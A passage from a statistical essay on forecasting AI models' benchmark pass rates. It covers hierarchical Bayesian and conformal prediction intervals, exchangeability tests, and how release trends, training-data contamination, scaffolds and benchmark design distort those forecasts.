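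Running all twenty models on twenty suites would average out most of the luck and the model-by-suite effects, but it would lower the upper end of that confidence interval only from 0.80 to about 0.71, because there would still be only five labs. Even if the evaluator knew each lab's level exactly, a standard deviation of 0.20 among the five levels would be compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57.

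*PACE* (2026), an analysis of published experiments with teams of language-model agents, shows the same problem in real data. One of its checks uses 318 paired comparisons from five studies, but they contain only 72 distinct baseline results. After a correction for clustering by study, those 72 results give 3.7 degrees of freedom, so the $t$ multiplier is about 2.9 instead of the 2.0 that would apply if they were independent.

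With so few labs, the prior in a Bayesian analysis strongly affects the interval's width. A common prior for a standard deviation is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. Luettgau and colleagues use half-normal priors with scales of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in their examples. The next table applies each scale to the lab effect in the example with five labs and four models per lab, using a rough calculation that holds the mean and the other standard deviations fixed.

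| Scale of the prior | Prior median for the lab standard deviation | 95% range for a new lab, known suite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 42–78% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 38–81% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 36–82% |

With a scale of 0.1, the range is almost the same as for a known lab, because the prior puts most of its weight on very small differences between labs and five labs provide too little evidence to change that. A scale of 0.5 is a more sensible default because it allows for both very small and fairly large differences. If a second reasonable scale moves the limits by more than a few points, the evaluator should report both intervals.

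### HiBayES as a worked framework

Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, to fit models of this general type to logs from Inspect, the institute's testing tool. The analyst specifies a statistical model and its priors, then simulates from the priors to check that they imply plausible scores. The program draws parameter values from the posterior distribution in four separate runs, which should agree. The analyst can then compare alternative models by their estimated accuracy on new data.

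One of the examples compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, which the paper calls subdomains of two domains. The effects are fully nested:

$$\text{model}_i \sim N(\mu, \sigma_1^2), \quad \text{domain}_{ij} \sim N(\text{model}_i, \sigma_2^2), \quad \text{subdomain}_{ijk} \sim N(\text{domain}_{ij}, \sigma_3^2).$$

This structure pulls each benchmark estimate towards the model's average for that domain, and each domain estimate towards the model's overall average. One reasoning benchmark can therefore inform the estimate for another, and the pull is strongest where data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues use the structure to compare models that have already been tested, and it suits that purpose.

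The nested structure has no suite effect that models share, which is a serious gap when predicting a new model's scores. Both models did much worse on DS-1000, a coding benchmark (about 37% and 50%), than on BoolQ, a reading benchmark (about 77% and 82%), and anyone predicting a third model's scores would expect the same pattern. But the nested structure gives the third model its own domain and subdomain effects, so its forecast is the same for both benchmarks. In the running example, leaving out the shared suite effect would move that effect's variance of 0.64 into the model-by-suite term. The range for a new lab's model on a known suite would then widen from 41–79% to 21–91%, no matter how many models had already been tested on that suite.

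The narrow priors would also need changing. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes 47% of coding items and 84% of reasoning items, and the prior for the standard deviation between domains has a scale of 0.1. The thousands of answers determine the two domain estimates almost completely, so the prior has little effect on them, but a forecast for a third domain would depend heavily on the prior. By a rough calculation, the prior would hold the standard deviation near 0.35 and give a 95% range of about 48% to 83% for the third domain's pass rate, which is narrower than the gap between the first two.

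The largest example, on the agent benchmark GAIA, does use crossed effects, with terms for the model, the difficulty level, the individual task and the reasoning effort, so a hard task lowers every model's chances. Most tasks had success rates close to 0% or 100% over repeated attempts. A beta-binomial distribution, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a plain binomial one. The 11,650 observations on 165 tasks come from only four AI models. With four values, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, so a forecast for a fifth model would again depend on the prior.

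Luettgau and colleagues list the prediction of an untested model from others by the same developer as future work. A crossed model in the same software could produce such a forecast in four steps:

1. Fit the crossed model to all past scores and keep several thousand posterior draws.
2. In each draw, use the drawn effects for any lab or suite that already has results.
3. Draw new effects for everything else, including the new model, from normal distributions with that draw's standard deviations.
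4. Convert the sum to a pass rate, simulate a count on the planned number of items, and take the middle 95% of the counts.

A follow-up study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares this type of model with three simpler methods. Ordinary confidence intervals and resampling of single items ignored the grouping and gave biased estimates. Resampling whole clusters accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling clusters. These comparisons used AI models that had already taken the tests, so they support the crossed model's estimates more directly than its forecasts.

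### Family effects and model size

Cai and colleagues have gone further towards forecasting. They group AI models into families, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2, whose members share an architecture and training methods but differ in size. They describe each family by several skills instead of the crossed model's single number for its level, and they also use each AI model's size and amount of training data.

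For model $i$ in family $l$ and benchmark $j$, the framework has three parts:

$$\theta_i = \alpha_l + \beta^{\top} x_i, \qquad \mu_{ij} = \gamma_j + \frac{1-\gamma_j}{1+\exp[-(\lambda_j^{\top}\theta_i + b_j)]},$$

$$Y_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\phi_j\mu_{ij},\ \phi_j(1-\mu_{ij})\big).$$

The vector $\theta_i$ of the model's skills is the sum of a random family effect $\alpha_l$ and a part that depends on $x_i$, which contains the logarithm of the number of parameters, the logarithm of the number of training tokens, and the product of the two logarithms. The loadings $\lambda_j$ determine how much each skill matters for a benchmark, and $b_j$ sets the benchmark's difficulty. The constant $\gamma_j$ is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 for questions with four options.

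The observed score $Y_{ij}$ then follows a beta distribution with mean $\mu_{ij}$, the expected score, and variance $\mu_{ij}(1-\mu_{ij})/(1+\phi_j)$. The single parameter $\phi_j$ accounts for both chance and unexplained differences between models, so the interval applies to a score on the full benchmark and would be too narrow for a score on a small sample of its items.

To compute an interval for an untested member of a known family, the algorithm repeats three draws many times:

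1. It draws the common parameters, such as $\beta$ and the loadings, from a normal distribution that describes their estimation error.
2. It draws the family effect $\alpha_l$ from its posterior distribution, given the scores of the family's members that have already taken tests.
3. It draws a score from the beta distribution for the new model's size and training data.

The interval is the middle 95% of the drawn scores, so it accounts for error in the parameters, uncertainty about the family and scatter around the expected score.

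Cai and colleagues fitted the framework to 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The combined data cover 285 models in 170 families, fewer than two models per family on average. There are so many families partly because a base model and its fine-tuned version count as separate families. A standard model-selection criterion favoured four skills, which they tied to mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning.

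Mathematics skill depended more on the amount of training data, while common sense and logical reasoning depended more on the number of parameters. Instruction following was less strongly related to both, probably because models mostly acquire it in later training stages. A forecast that used one growth rate for all benchmarks would miss these differences.

Cai and colleagues tested the intervals by withholding models such as Qwen-2-72B, Meta-Llama-3-70B and Yi-1.5-34B, along with all same-size models derived from them. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the observed scores. Most were fairly narrow, but those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, were wide. Scores on these two benchmarks don't rise steadily with model size. Most of the width came from scatter around the expected score, so more precise parameter estimates would not have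 narrowed the intervals much.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't test forecasts for a new lab, because the training data included smaller members of every test family. The algorithm could therefore estimate each family's effect before predicting the larger member's score. For a family with no results, it would have to draw $\alpha_l$ from the distribution of effects across all families, which would usually widen the interval. Testing that case would require withholding whole families, along with their fine-tuned relatives.

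"Nearly all" is also a loose measure of coverage. A model that does better than expected may do so on several benchmarks at once, so a dozen intervals for one model provide less evidence than a dozen intervals for different models. The method is also hard to apply to commercial models, because many developers don't publish the parameter and token counts it requires.

### Intervals that assume no distribution

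The methods so far assume that the group effects are normally distributed. NIST found that well-specified mixed models estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods, but also notes that they rely on more assumptions, some of which analysts can check against the data. Normality is even harder to check with five labs than with ten models, so an interval that doesn't assume it is attractive.

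The simplest of these intervals uses only the ranks of the scores. With ten exchangeable past scores, the range from the lowest to the highest has 82% coverage (9/11). For the invented models, it runs from 96 to 155 passes. A $t$-based interval with the same stated coverage would run from about 97 to 151, so dropping the normal assumption widens the interval by only about 5 passes here.

The real cost is that ten scores can't support a higher coverage. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, give the general rule. With $n$ past scores in ascending order, an interval with coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ runs from score number $r$ to score number $s$, where

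$$r = \lfloor (n+1)\,\alpha/2 \rfloor, \qquad s = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha/2) \rceil.$$

The brackets round $r$ down and $s$ up. If $n$ is smaller than $2/\alpha - 1$, these positions lie outside the list, and the only interval with guaranteed coverage is 0% to 100%. A 95% interval therefore needs at least 39 scores, and a 90% interval needs at least 19. A single upper or lower limit with 95% coverage also needs only 19, because all the permitted error is on one side.

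These numbers apply to independent groups. If ten models come from five labs and the eleventh comes from a sixth, the ten scores are not exchangeable with the new one. An evaluator could pick one model at random from each lab, but the range of those five scores has only 67% coverage. A guaranteed 95% interval for a new lab would need results from 39 labs on one suite, which few evaluators are likely to have.

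### Using all of a lab's models

Picking one model per lab discards the other models' scores, so Dunn and colleagues examine several ways to use all the data. Their methods apply to observations that come in groups. For pass rates, each group can be a lab, and its observations can be its models' scores on one suite. The target is then the score of one model from a new lab.

Pooling first calculates, for each group, the share of its observations below every possible value. It then averages those shares, so a lab with twenty models counts no more than a lab with two. The limits of a 95% interval are the points where the average share reaches 2.5% and 97.5%. The method works with any number of groups, but Dunn and colleagues prove correct coverage only as the number of groups approaches infinity. With the ten invented scores, it would give a nominal 95% interval of 96 to 155, although that range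 could be guaranteed only 82% coverage even if all ten models were independent.

Single subsampling picks one observation at random from each group and applies the rank rule to those observations. It guarantees the stated coverage, but the result depends on the random choice. On one simulated data set with 100 groups, Dunn and colleagues obtained lower limits from −3.6 to −1.7, where an ideal lower limit was about −2.3.

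Repeated subsampling makes the choice many times and averages the results, so the limits are much more stable. For any candidate value, each subsample gives a p-value, which is small if the value would be unusually high or low among the selected observations. The interval contains all the values whose average p-value is at least $\alpha$. The original proof guarantees coverage of only $1-2\alpha$, or 90% for a nominal 95% interval, although coverage in the simulations was close to or above the nominal level.

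A fourth method, double conformal, builds an interval within each group and then combines the intervals' limits across groups. It guarantees the stated coverage but splits the permitted error between the two stages, which makes its intervals much longer than necessary. Its simulated 90% intervals contained nearly all new observations and were 7.8 to 8.6 units long with 200 or more groups, compared with an ideal length of about 4.7.

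In the main simulation, group means had a standard deviation of 1, as did observations around their group's mean. Pooling produced the shortest 90% intervals, but their coverage was too low with about 35 groups or fewer. Both subsampling methods tended to produce higher coverage than necessary when there were few groups. Dunn and colleagues recommend pooling where approximate coverage is acceptable, and repeated subsampling where coverage must be guaranteed. Evaluators rarely have results from more than 35 labs, so pooled intervals would usually be too narrow for them.

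### Hierarchical exchangeability

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines the assumption behind such methods, called hierarchical exchangeability. Data are hierarchically exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when whole groups are reordered and when the observations within any one group are reordered. For scores, this means that an evaluator has no reason to expect one lab to do better than another, or one of a lab's models to do better than the rest. The invented data probably fail the condition on models within a lab, since every lab's later model has the higher score.

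Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, starts by splitting the groups. One part serves to fit a prediction rule, which could be as simple as an average or could use a model's size. The remaining $K_1$ groups calibrate the rule. For each of their observations, the method computes the absolute prediction error $e_{ki}$, where $k$ is the group and $i$ the observation. The interval is the prediction for the new model plus or minus a threshold $T$, the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the weighted distribution

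$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} \frac{1}{(K_1+1)N_k}\,\delta_{e_{ki}} + \frac{1}{K_1+1}\,\delta_{\infty}.$$

Here $\delta$ denotes a point mass, and the coefficient in front of it is its weight. Each calibration group has the same total weight, divided equally among its $N_k$ observations. The last term gives that same total weight to an infinite error, which represents the new group's unknown error.

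The method guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for any distribution that satisfies hierarchical exchangeability. For a 95% interval, the infinite error's share must be no more than 5%, so the method needs at least 19 calibration groups in addition to the groups used for fitting. The rank rule needs 39. This method needs fewer because it uses one threshold for both directions, which also makes the interval symmetrical. A symmetrical interval fits poorly near 0% or 100% unless the evaluator works on the log-odds scale.

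Lee and colleagues also prove stronger results for two of the older methods, in versions that use a fitted prediction rule. Pooling has coverage of at least $1-\alpha-(1-\alpha)/(K_1+1)$. For a nominal 95% interval, this lower bound is 86% with 10 calibration groups and 94% with 100. Repeated subsampling has the full $1-\alpha$ guarantee if the group sizes are also exchangeable.

Their simulations used half of the groups for fitting and aimed for 80% coverage:

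| Data | Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups of 2 | Pooling | 76.6% | 4.36 |
| 20 groups of 2 | Single subsampling | 81.8% | 4.82 |
| 20 groups of 2 | Hierarchical conformal | 85.5% | 5.42 |
| 100 groups of 5 | Pooling | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| 100 groups of 5 | Single subsampling | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| 100 groups of 5 | Hierarchical conformal | 81.3% | 3.84 |

With 20 groups, the guarantee requires intervals 24% wider than pooling produces. With 100 groups, they are only 4% wider, and all three methods come close to the target.

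### When the new group already has some results

All these methods predict the first observation from an unseen group. But a new model often comes from a lab whose earlier models have already been run on the suite. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses those models' results to adjust the interval's centre and width.

If the new group has $o$ observations, the method sets aside some of the reference groups with more than $o$ observations for calibration. It chooses one of these at random as a "donor", removes it from the calibration data and assigns its size to the new group. This makes the new group comparable with the others, as though it had a full set of observations but only the first $o$ were visible. The method then estimates the group's own average from half of the visible observations and blends it with a prediction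 from the other reference groups. It does the same for every calibration group. The remaining visible observations help to set the threshold, and a smaller share of the weight goes to the infinite error.

The guarantee is again coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 reference groups of 21 observations each and large differences between groups:

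| Observations from the new group | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average width, 90% interval | 34.2 | 27.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 13.6 |
| Coverage, 90% interval | 92.4% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Average width, 95% interval | infinite | infinite | infinite | 21.3 | 15.8 |

The original hierarchical method does not use the new group's observations. Its 90% interval had an average width of 33.5, and its 95% interval was always infinite because only 10 groups remained for calibration. In a test with incomes in Californian districts, using 20 observations from the new district reduced the average width of the 90% interval by 67%, from about $531,000 to $175,000. Coverage fell from 98% to 94%, still above the 90% target.

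The gains are large, but they require more data than most labs have. In the simulation, the 95% interval was finite only with at least 14 observations from the new group, and a lab rarely has 14 separate models on one suite. With five observations, the 90% interval was about a fifth narrower than with none.

The assumptions are also strict. The number of observations in a group must be unrelated to their values, but labs with good results may attract more funding and release more models. Observations within a group must be independent draws from one distribution, which fails for a lab whose models improve with each release. Mallick and colleagues report that moderate violations of the group-size condition had little effect in their simulations, but the guarantee no longer holds when that condition is violated.

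The number of available labs therefore largely decides which method an evaluator can use:

| Method | Minimum groups for 90% | Minimum groups for 95% | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank rule or single subsampling | 19 | 39 | $1-\alpha$ |
| Repeated subsampling | 20 | 40 | $1-2\alpha$, or $1-\alpha$ under stronger conditions |
| Double conformal | 39, with 39 observations each | 79, with 79 observations each | $1-\alpha$ |
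| Hierarchical conformal | 9, plus groups for fitting | 19, plus groups for fitting | $1-\alpha$ |
| Pooling | none | none | below $1-\alpha$ with few groups |

With five or ten labs, the crossed model is the only practical way to get a 95% interval for a new lab, and the evaluator should state the prior for the lab effect next to the result. The range of scores, taking one at random from each lab, is also useful alongside that interval if it is labeled with its true coverage, which is 67% for five labs and 82% for ten.

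## Why earlier models may not represent the next one, and how to test it

Most of the intervals described so far assume that past and future models are exchangeable. This assumption often fails for AI models because developers try to make each release better than the last. An evaluator can test for some of these failures before relying on an interval.

### What exchangeability requires

Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_{11}$ be the scores in order of release, before anyone has seen them. They are exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$ of the numbers 1 to 11,

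$$P(Y_1 \le y_1, \dots, Y_{11} \le y_{11}) = P(Y_{\sigma(1)} \le y_1, \dots, Y_{\sigma(11)} \le y_{11}).$$

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If a suite's items turn out harder than expected, all eleven scores fall together, so they are correlated, but swapping any two models still leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged.

Exchangeability rules out a trend in expected scores. If we keep the limit $y_1$ and let the others go to infinity, the equation implies that every model's score has the same distribution, and therefore the same expected value. So if we expect the eleventh model to do better than the first, we can't treat the list as exchangeable.

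Under exchangeability, all orders of the eleven scores are also equally likely, if we ignore ties, so the newest model has a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of beating all ten earlier ones. Most people who follow AI would put the chance much higher for a leading laboratory's next model.

### Testing the running example

The simplest test compares the order of release with the order of the scores. Ranked from lowest to highest, the ten invented scores have ranks 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 9, 7, 8 and 10. With $d_j$ for the difference between model $j$'s place in the release order and its score's rank, Spearman's rank correlation is

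$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{k(k^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{990} \approx 0.93.$$

Of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten scores, only 607 give a correlation this high, which is about one in 6,000.

Another test counts records, meaning scores higher than all earlier ones. Under exchangeability, the $j$-th model sets a record with probability $1/j$, so the expected number among ten models is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/10 \approx 2.9$. The running example has five (models 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10). But five or more records would occur in about 9% of random orders, so this test alone is weak evidence against exchangeability. It also does not count near misses, although every model from the third on was either the best or second best so far when it was released.

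If scores are grouped by laboratory, the evaluator can also compare models within each lab. In all five invented labs, the second model scored higher than the first. If the order within each lab were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 32.

With only ten models, these tests detect only strong trends. The rank correlation must be at least about 0.56 for fewer than 5% of random orders to match it, and a real but noisy trend can easily fall short of that. The tests also cover only the ten past models, so if the eleventh is the first to use a new training method, the old scores could pass every test and still predict its pass rate poorly.

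### What an unmodelled trend does to the interval

A straight line through the ten counts rises by about 5.5 passes per release. A steady rise of $b$ passes per release adds $b^2k(k+1)/12$ to the sample variance of $k$ scores and puts the next score $b(k+1)/2$ above their mean. In the running example, the rise adds about 274 to the variance and puts the next score about 30 passes above the mean.

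Earlier, we attributed 279 of the observed variance of 326 to real differences between models, but the trend accounts for 274 of the 326. The remaining 52 is only slightly more than the binomial variance of 47, so models released at the same time might differ very little.

If the rise continues, the eleventh model should pass about 154 items, but the interval from 81 to 167 is centred on 124. The chance of a score above 167 is then roughly 10% instead of 2.5%, while a score below 81 is almost impossible. If a faulty installation caused the new model to score only 110, it would be 44 passes below its expected score but still inside the interval, so the interval would not reveal the fault.

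The two errors partly offset each other. If ten scores rose in a straight line, the eleventh would be 1.8 standard deviations above their mean. The interval extends 2.4 standard deviations either side of the mean, so it would contain the next score every time, even though its centre was wrong. An evaluator who checks only whether scores fall inside the interval can therefore miss a steady trend for a long time. The error shows up if the evaluator keeps using the same interval, because by the fourteenth invented model the expected count is about 170, above the upper limit.

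### Progress between releases

Newer models usually benefit from more computing power, better data and better training methods. On agent benchmarks, the resulting gains have been larger than the differences between models of the same age. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs released in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often human judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists five earlier results from 1.25% to 4.17% and three newer ones of 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 17.9%, 20.8% and 21.3% for three models released in September 2026, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

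Applying the $t$-based formula to the log-odds of these scores at each stage gives the following intervals:

| Earlier models | 95% interval | Scores that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6–9% | 6.3%, 8.3%, 15.8% |
| 8 | 0.5–27% | 17.9%, 20.8%, 21.3% |
| 11 | 0.5–47% | 41.3% |

Each of the seven later scores is higher than all the scores used to predict it, which would happen about once in 110,000 cases if the scores were exchangeable. Six of the seven still fall inside their intervals, but the last does so only because the trend has made its interval so wide. That interval is centred on about 6%, although the three latest models had all scored around 20%. Some of the rise comes from the better supporting software that the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models.

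Scores can also jump suddenly after a period of little change. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores between 40.8% and 45.3% for four earlier models on a software engineering benchmark. Those scores vary less than their margins of error of about six points would suggest, so a random-effects analysis would estimate the between-model variance as zero. Even the conservative $t$-based formula gives a prediction interval of only 35% to 50%, and Fable 5 scored 65.5%. Close agreement among the latest models' scores is therefore weak evidence that the next model will score similarly.

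### Releases that must beat their predecessors

Public scores come only from models that developers decided to release. This selection alone does not break exchangeability. If every developer trains three candidates and releases the best, the released models are all better than typical candidates, but no release has an advantage over another.

The condition fails when the release rule depends on earlier models' scores. Suppose lab E, whose last model passed 155 items, will release a successor only if it does better. Within the interval from 81 to 167, only counts from 156 to 167 are then possible. Lab A's threshold is 121, so its next model could fall in much more of the interval. A lab may be using such a rule if its new models almost never score below its old ones, especially on the benchmarks it features in announcements.

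Forecasters can introduce the same selection themselves. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) study the best models available at each date, so they keep a model only if no earlier one scored higher. This suits their purpose because they fit a trend to the selected models, but the rule would be harmful without a trend. In the running example, it keeps the five record scores, which give a $t$-based interval of 68 to 190. The next record must be above 155, so about 70% of that range is impossible.

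### Models with shared ancestry

Two models may start from the same base model, or one may learn from the other's outputs, a method called distillation. Their strengths and weaknesses are then partly copies. Suppose the true pass rates of any two of $k$ past models have a correlation of $r$. Their average is then only as informative as the average of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

unrelated models. With ten models and $r = 0.3$, that is 2.7. Related models also resemble each other, so their sample variance is 30% too low as an estimate of how much unrelated models differ.

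If the new model is as correlated with the ten related models as they are with each other, all eleven are still exchangeable and a nominal 95% interval from the ten keeps its coverage. If the new model has a separate origin, coverage drops to about 88%, assuming normal scores and ignoring sampling error, and the new score may fall above or below the interval.

Developers rarely disclose fully how their models are related, so an evaluator usually has to infer it from results. Models that give the same wrong answers on the same items are likely to be related. Similar patterns of scores also help identify related models, and may be more informative than the developer's name. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target model's, their predictions became clearly worse. Removing all models from the target's provider had a weaker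 effect that did not meet their standard of evidence.

### Items seen in training

A model trained on a benchmark's items can pass some of them from memory. Newer models are more likely to have seen the items because a public benchmark has had more time to spread through the web pages that developers use as training data. Pass rates therefore rise from older to newer models even if ability stays the same. An interval based on these pass rates will be too high for a new set of items.

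OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, each from a different company, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original human-written fix or specific details of the problem statement for some tasks.

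The other reason was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name that the task description doesn't include. These flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task except these would score about 84%.

The flawed tasks can also help detect contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning used release notes that the task had not supplied. An evaluator can check for contamination by tracking success on items with known faults, or by comparing results on old items and newly written ones of similar difficulty. If newer models improve much more on the old items, the trend is at least partly due to exposure to them.

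### New methods, tools and test setups

The biggest score changes have often come from new ways of using or training models. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. Leading models scored under 1% at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still gives 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists four more scores from July and August: 0.32%, 2.11%, 7.78% and 30.16%.

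On the ordinary percentage scale, the $t$-based interval from these six scores ends at about 40%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which describes the model as a "step-function change". An interval on the log-odds scale would have contained that score, but only because it runs from 0.004% to 86%. (ARC-AGI-3 also rewards solving a level in few actions, so its score isn't strictly a pass rate.)

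The same model scored 99.9% on an adapted setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted one preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Scores on the standard setup also ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on reasoning effort. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this score also required an adapted setup.

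This problem also arose before ARC-AGI-3. Pimpale and colleagues obtained about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold with the same model reached 62.2%. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones, and warned that both left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer. The best reported score in February was 80.9%.

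Changes after release can also affect a model's score. Mercor found that Fable 5's score on Mercor's benchmark fell from 65.5% to 54.8% when Anthropic re-released the model with a new cybersecurity filter, because the filter passed many harmless coding requests to an older model.

An automated grader that is accurate on earlier models can be inaccurate on new ones. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models, where it agreed with the human pass rate of about 3%. On two newer models, it gave pass rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, while human judges gave 6.3% and 8.3%. Comparing the automated scores with a prediction interval built from human scores would have greatly overstated progress.

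The best check for a change of setup is to rerun one or two old models in the new setup. If their scores change a lot, the old scores belong to a different population. Subtracting that difference from the new model's score is risky, though, because a setup may help some models more than others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from much the same changes that removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's failures.

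### Suites near 0% or 100%

A suite that is far too hard or too easy hides differences between models. Ten models in ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the three suites, so an interval based on their sample variance would have zero width. On ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

When earlier models score near zero, the estimated spread is too small to cover the scores of later models that begin to succeed, as the first five Remote Labor Index scores illustrate. Near the top, a fitted trend may predict gains that are no longer possible. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. For instance, Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified would have required a model to pass at least 17 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI later found to be flawed.

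Models' scores can split into two groups. Of the fifteen ARC-AGI-3 scores in ARC Prize's list from September to November 2026, six are above 96%, seven are at about 10% or below, and only two are in between. Some of the split may come from differences in setup, which the list doesn't label. No single average describes these scores well, and a 95% interval that treats all fifteen as one population would have to run from almost 0% to almost 100%. Four of the seven low scores belong to models with Small, Flash or Haiku in their names, so the type of model is a better guide than the average. Several tied scores at one end of the range, or a gap in the middle, suggest that the past models should be separated into groups or the suite replaced.

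### Suites built to defeat current models

Benchmark makers often want tasks that current models fail. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI tasks as hard for AI systems but easy for humans, and ARC Prize releases harder versions as models improve. Early scores on such a suite are low by design, so they are weak evidence of how quickly later models will succeed.

If the makers choose items by testing models on them, the early scores are also biased. Return to the two-block suite, with its 100 easy items (a 95% chance of a pass) and 100 hard ones (29%). Suppose the makers run one average model once and keep only the items it failed, on average 5 easy and 71 hard. Its recorded score on those items is 0%. A different model of exactly the same strength, whose luck is independent, would be expected to pass

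$$5 \times 0.95 + 71 \times 0.29 \approx 25$$

of the 76, or 33%. The makers' selection would look like a leap in ability. To check for this, an evaluator can rerun the models that the makers used as a filter. If their scores rise on a second attempt, their original scores should not go into the interval.

### When a fitted trend breaks

One way to handle a trend in pass rates is to fit a line and predict from it. This assumes that the departures from the line are exchangeable, rather than the pass rates themselves, so the next model must follow the same line as the earlier ones.

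Recent evidence suggests that the trend line itself can change. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

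The size of the change is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. An evaluator therefore can't simply double the slope, especially for another company's model.

If the rise per model in the running example doubled after the tenth model, the old line would be about 5 passes too low for the eleventh model and 16 too low for the thirteenth. No one could have predicted this change from the first ten scores.

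A break of similar size has happened before. METR also measures the length of tasks that models can complete, in human working time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from about 7 months to about 3.5 when the analysis used only more recent models. Over one year, task length would grow by a factor of 3.3 at the older rate and about 10 at the newer one.

### Where exchangeability is a fair approximation

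Over a short period, the differences between comparable models can outweigh the trend. Excluding the cheaper Sonnet, Haiku and Flash lines, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released nine leading models from September to November 2026 that have ARC-AGI-2 scores on ARC Prize's list. In order of release, they scored 90.0%, 95.0%, 93.3%, 94.2%, 91.3%, 93.8%, 94.2%, 92.5% and 95.8%. The rank correlation between score and release date is 0.35, and nearly one in five random orderings would give a correlation at least that high. A $t$-based prediction interval calculated from the first eight scores is about 89% to 97%, which contains the ninth.

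For this group, an interval that assumes the models are exchangeable is narrow enough to be useful, and the scores are high enough to leave little room for an upward trend. The evaluator should define the group by something other than the scores, such as the developer's product line, because leaving out models that did badly would make any group look uniform.

On less saturated benchmarks, models of similar age are harder to treat as exchangeable. Anthropic's table compares Fable 5.2 with four other models released between September and November 2026. Fable 5.2 comes first on nine of the ten benchmarks that have percentage scores for it and at least three of the others. If the models were exchangeable, we would expect it to come first on about two. This is weaker evidence than results from ten separate models would be, because all ten results come from one model and Anthropic chose which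 benchmarks to show. It still suggests that similar release dates are not enough to treat models as exchangeable.

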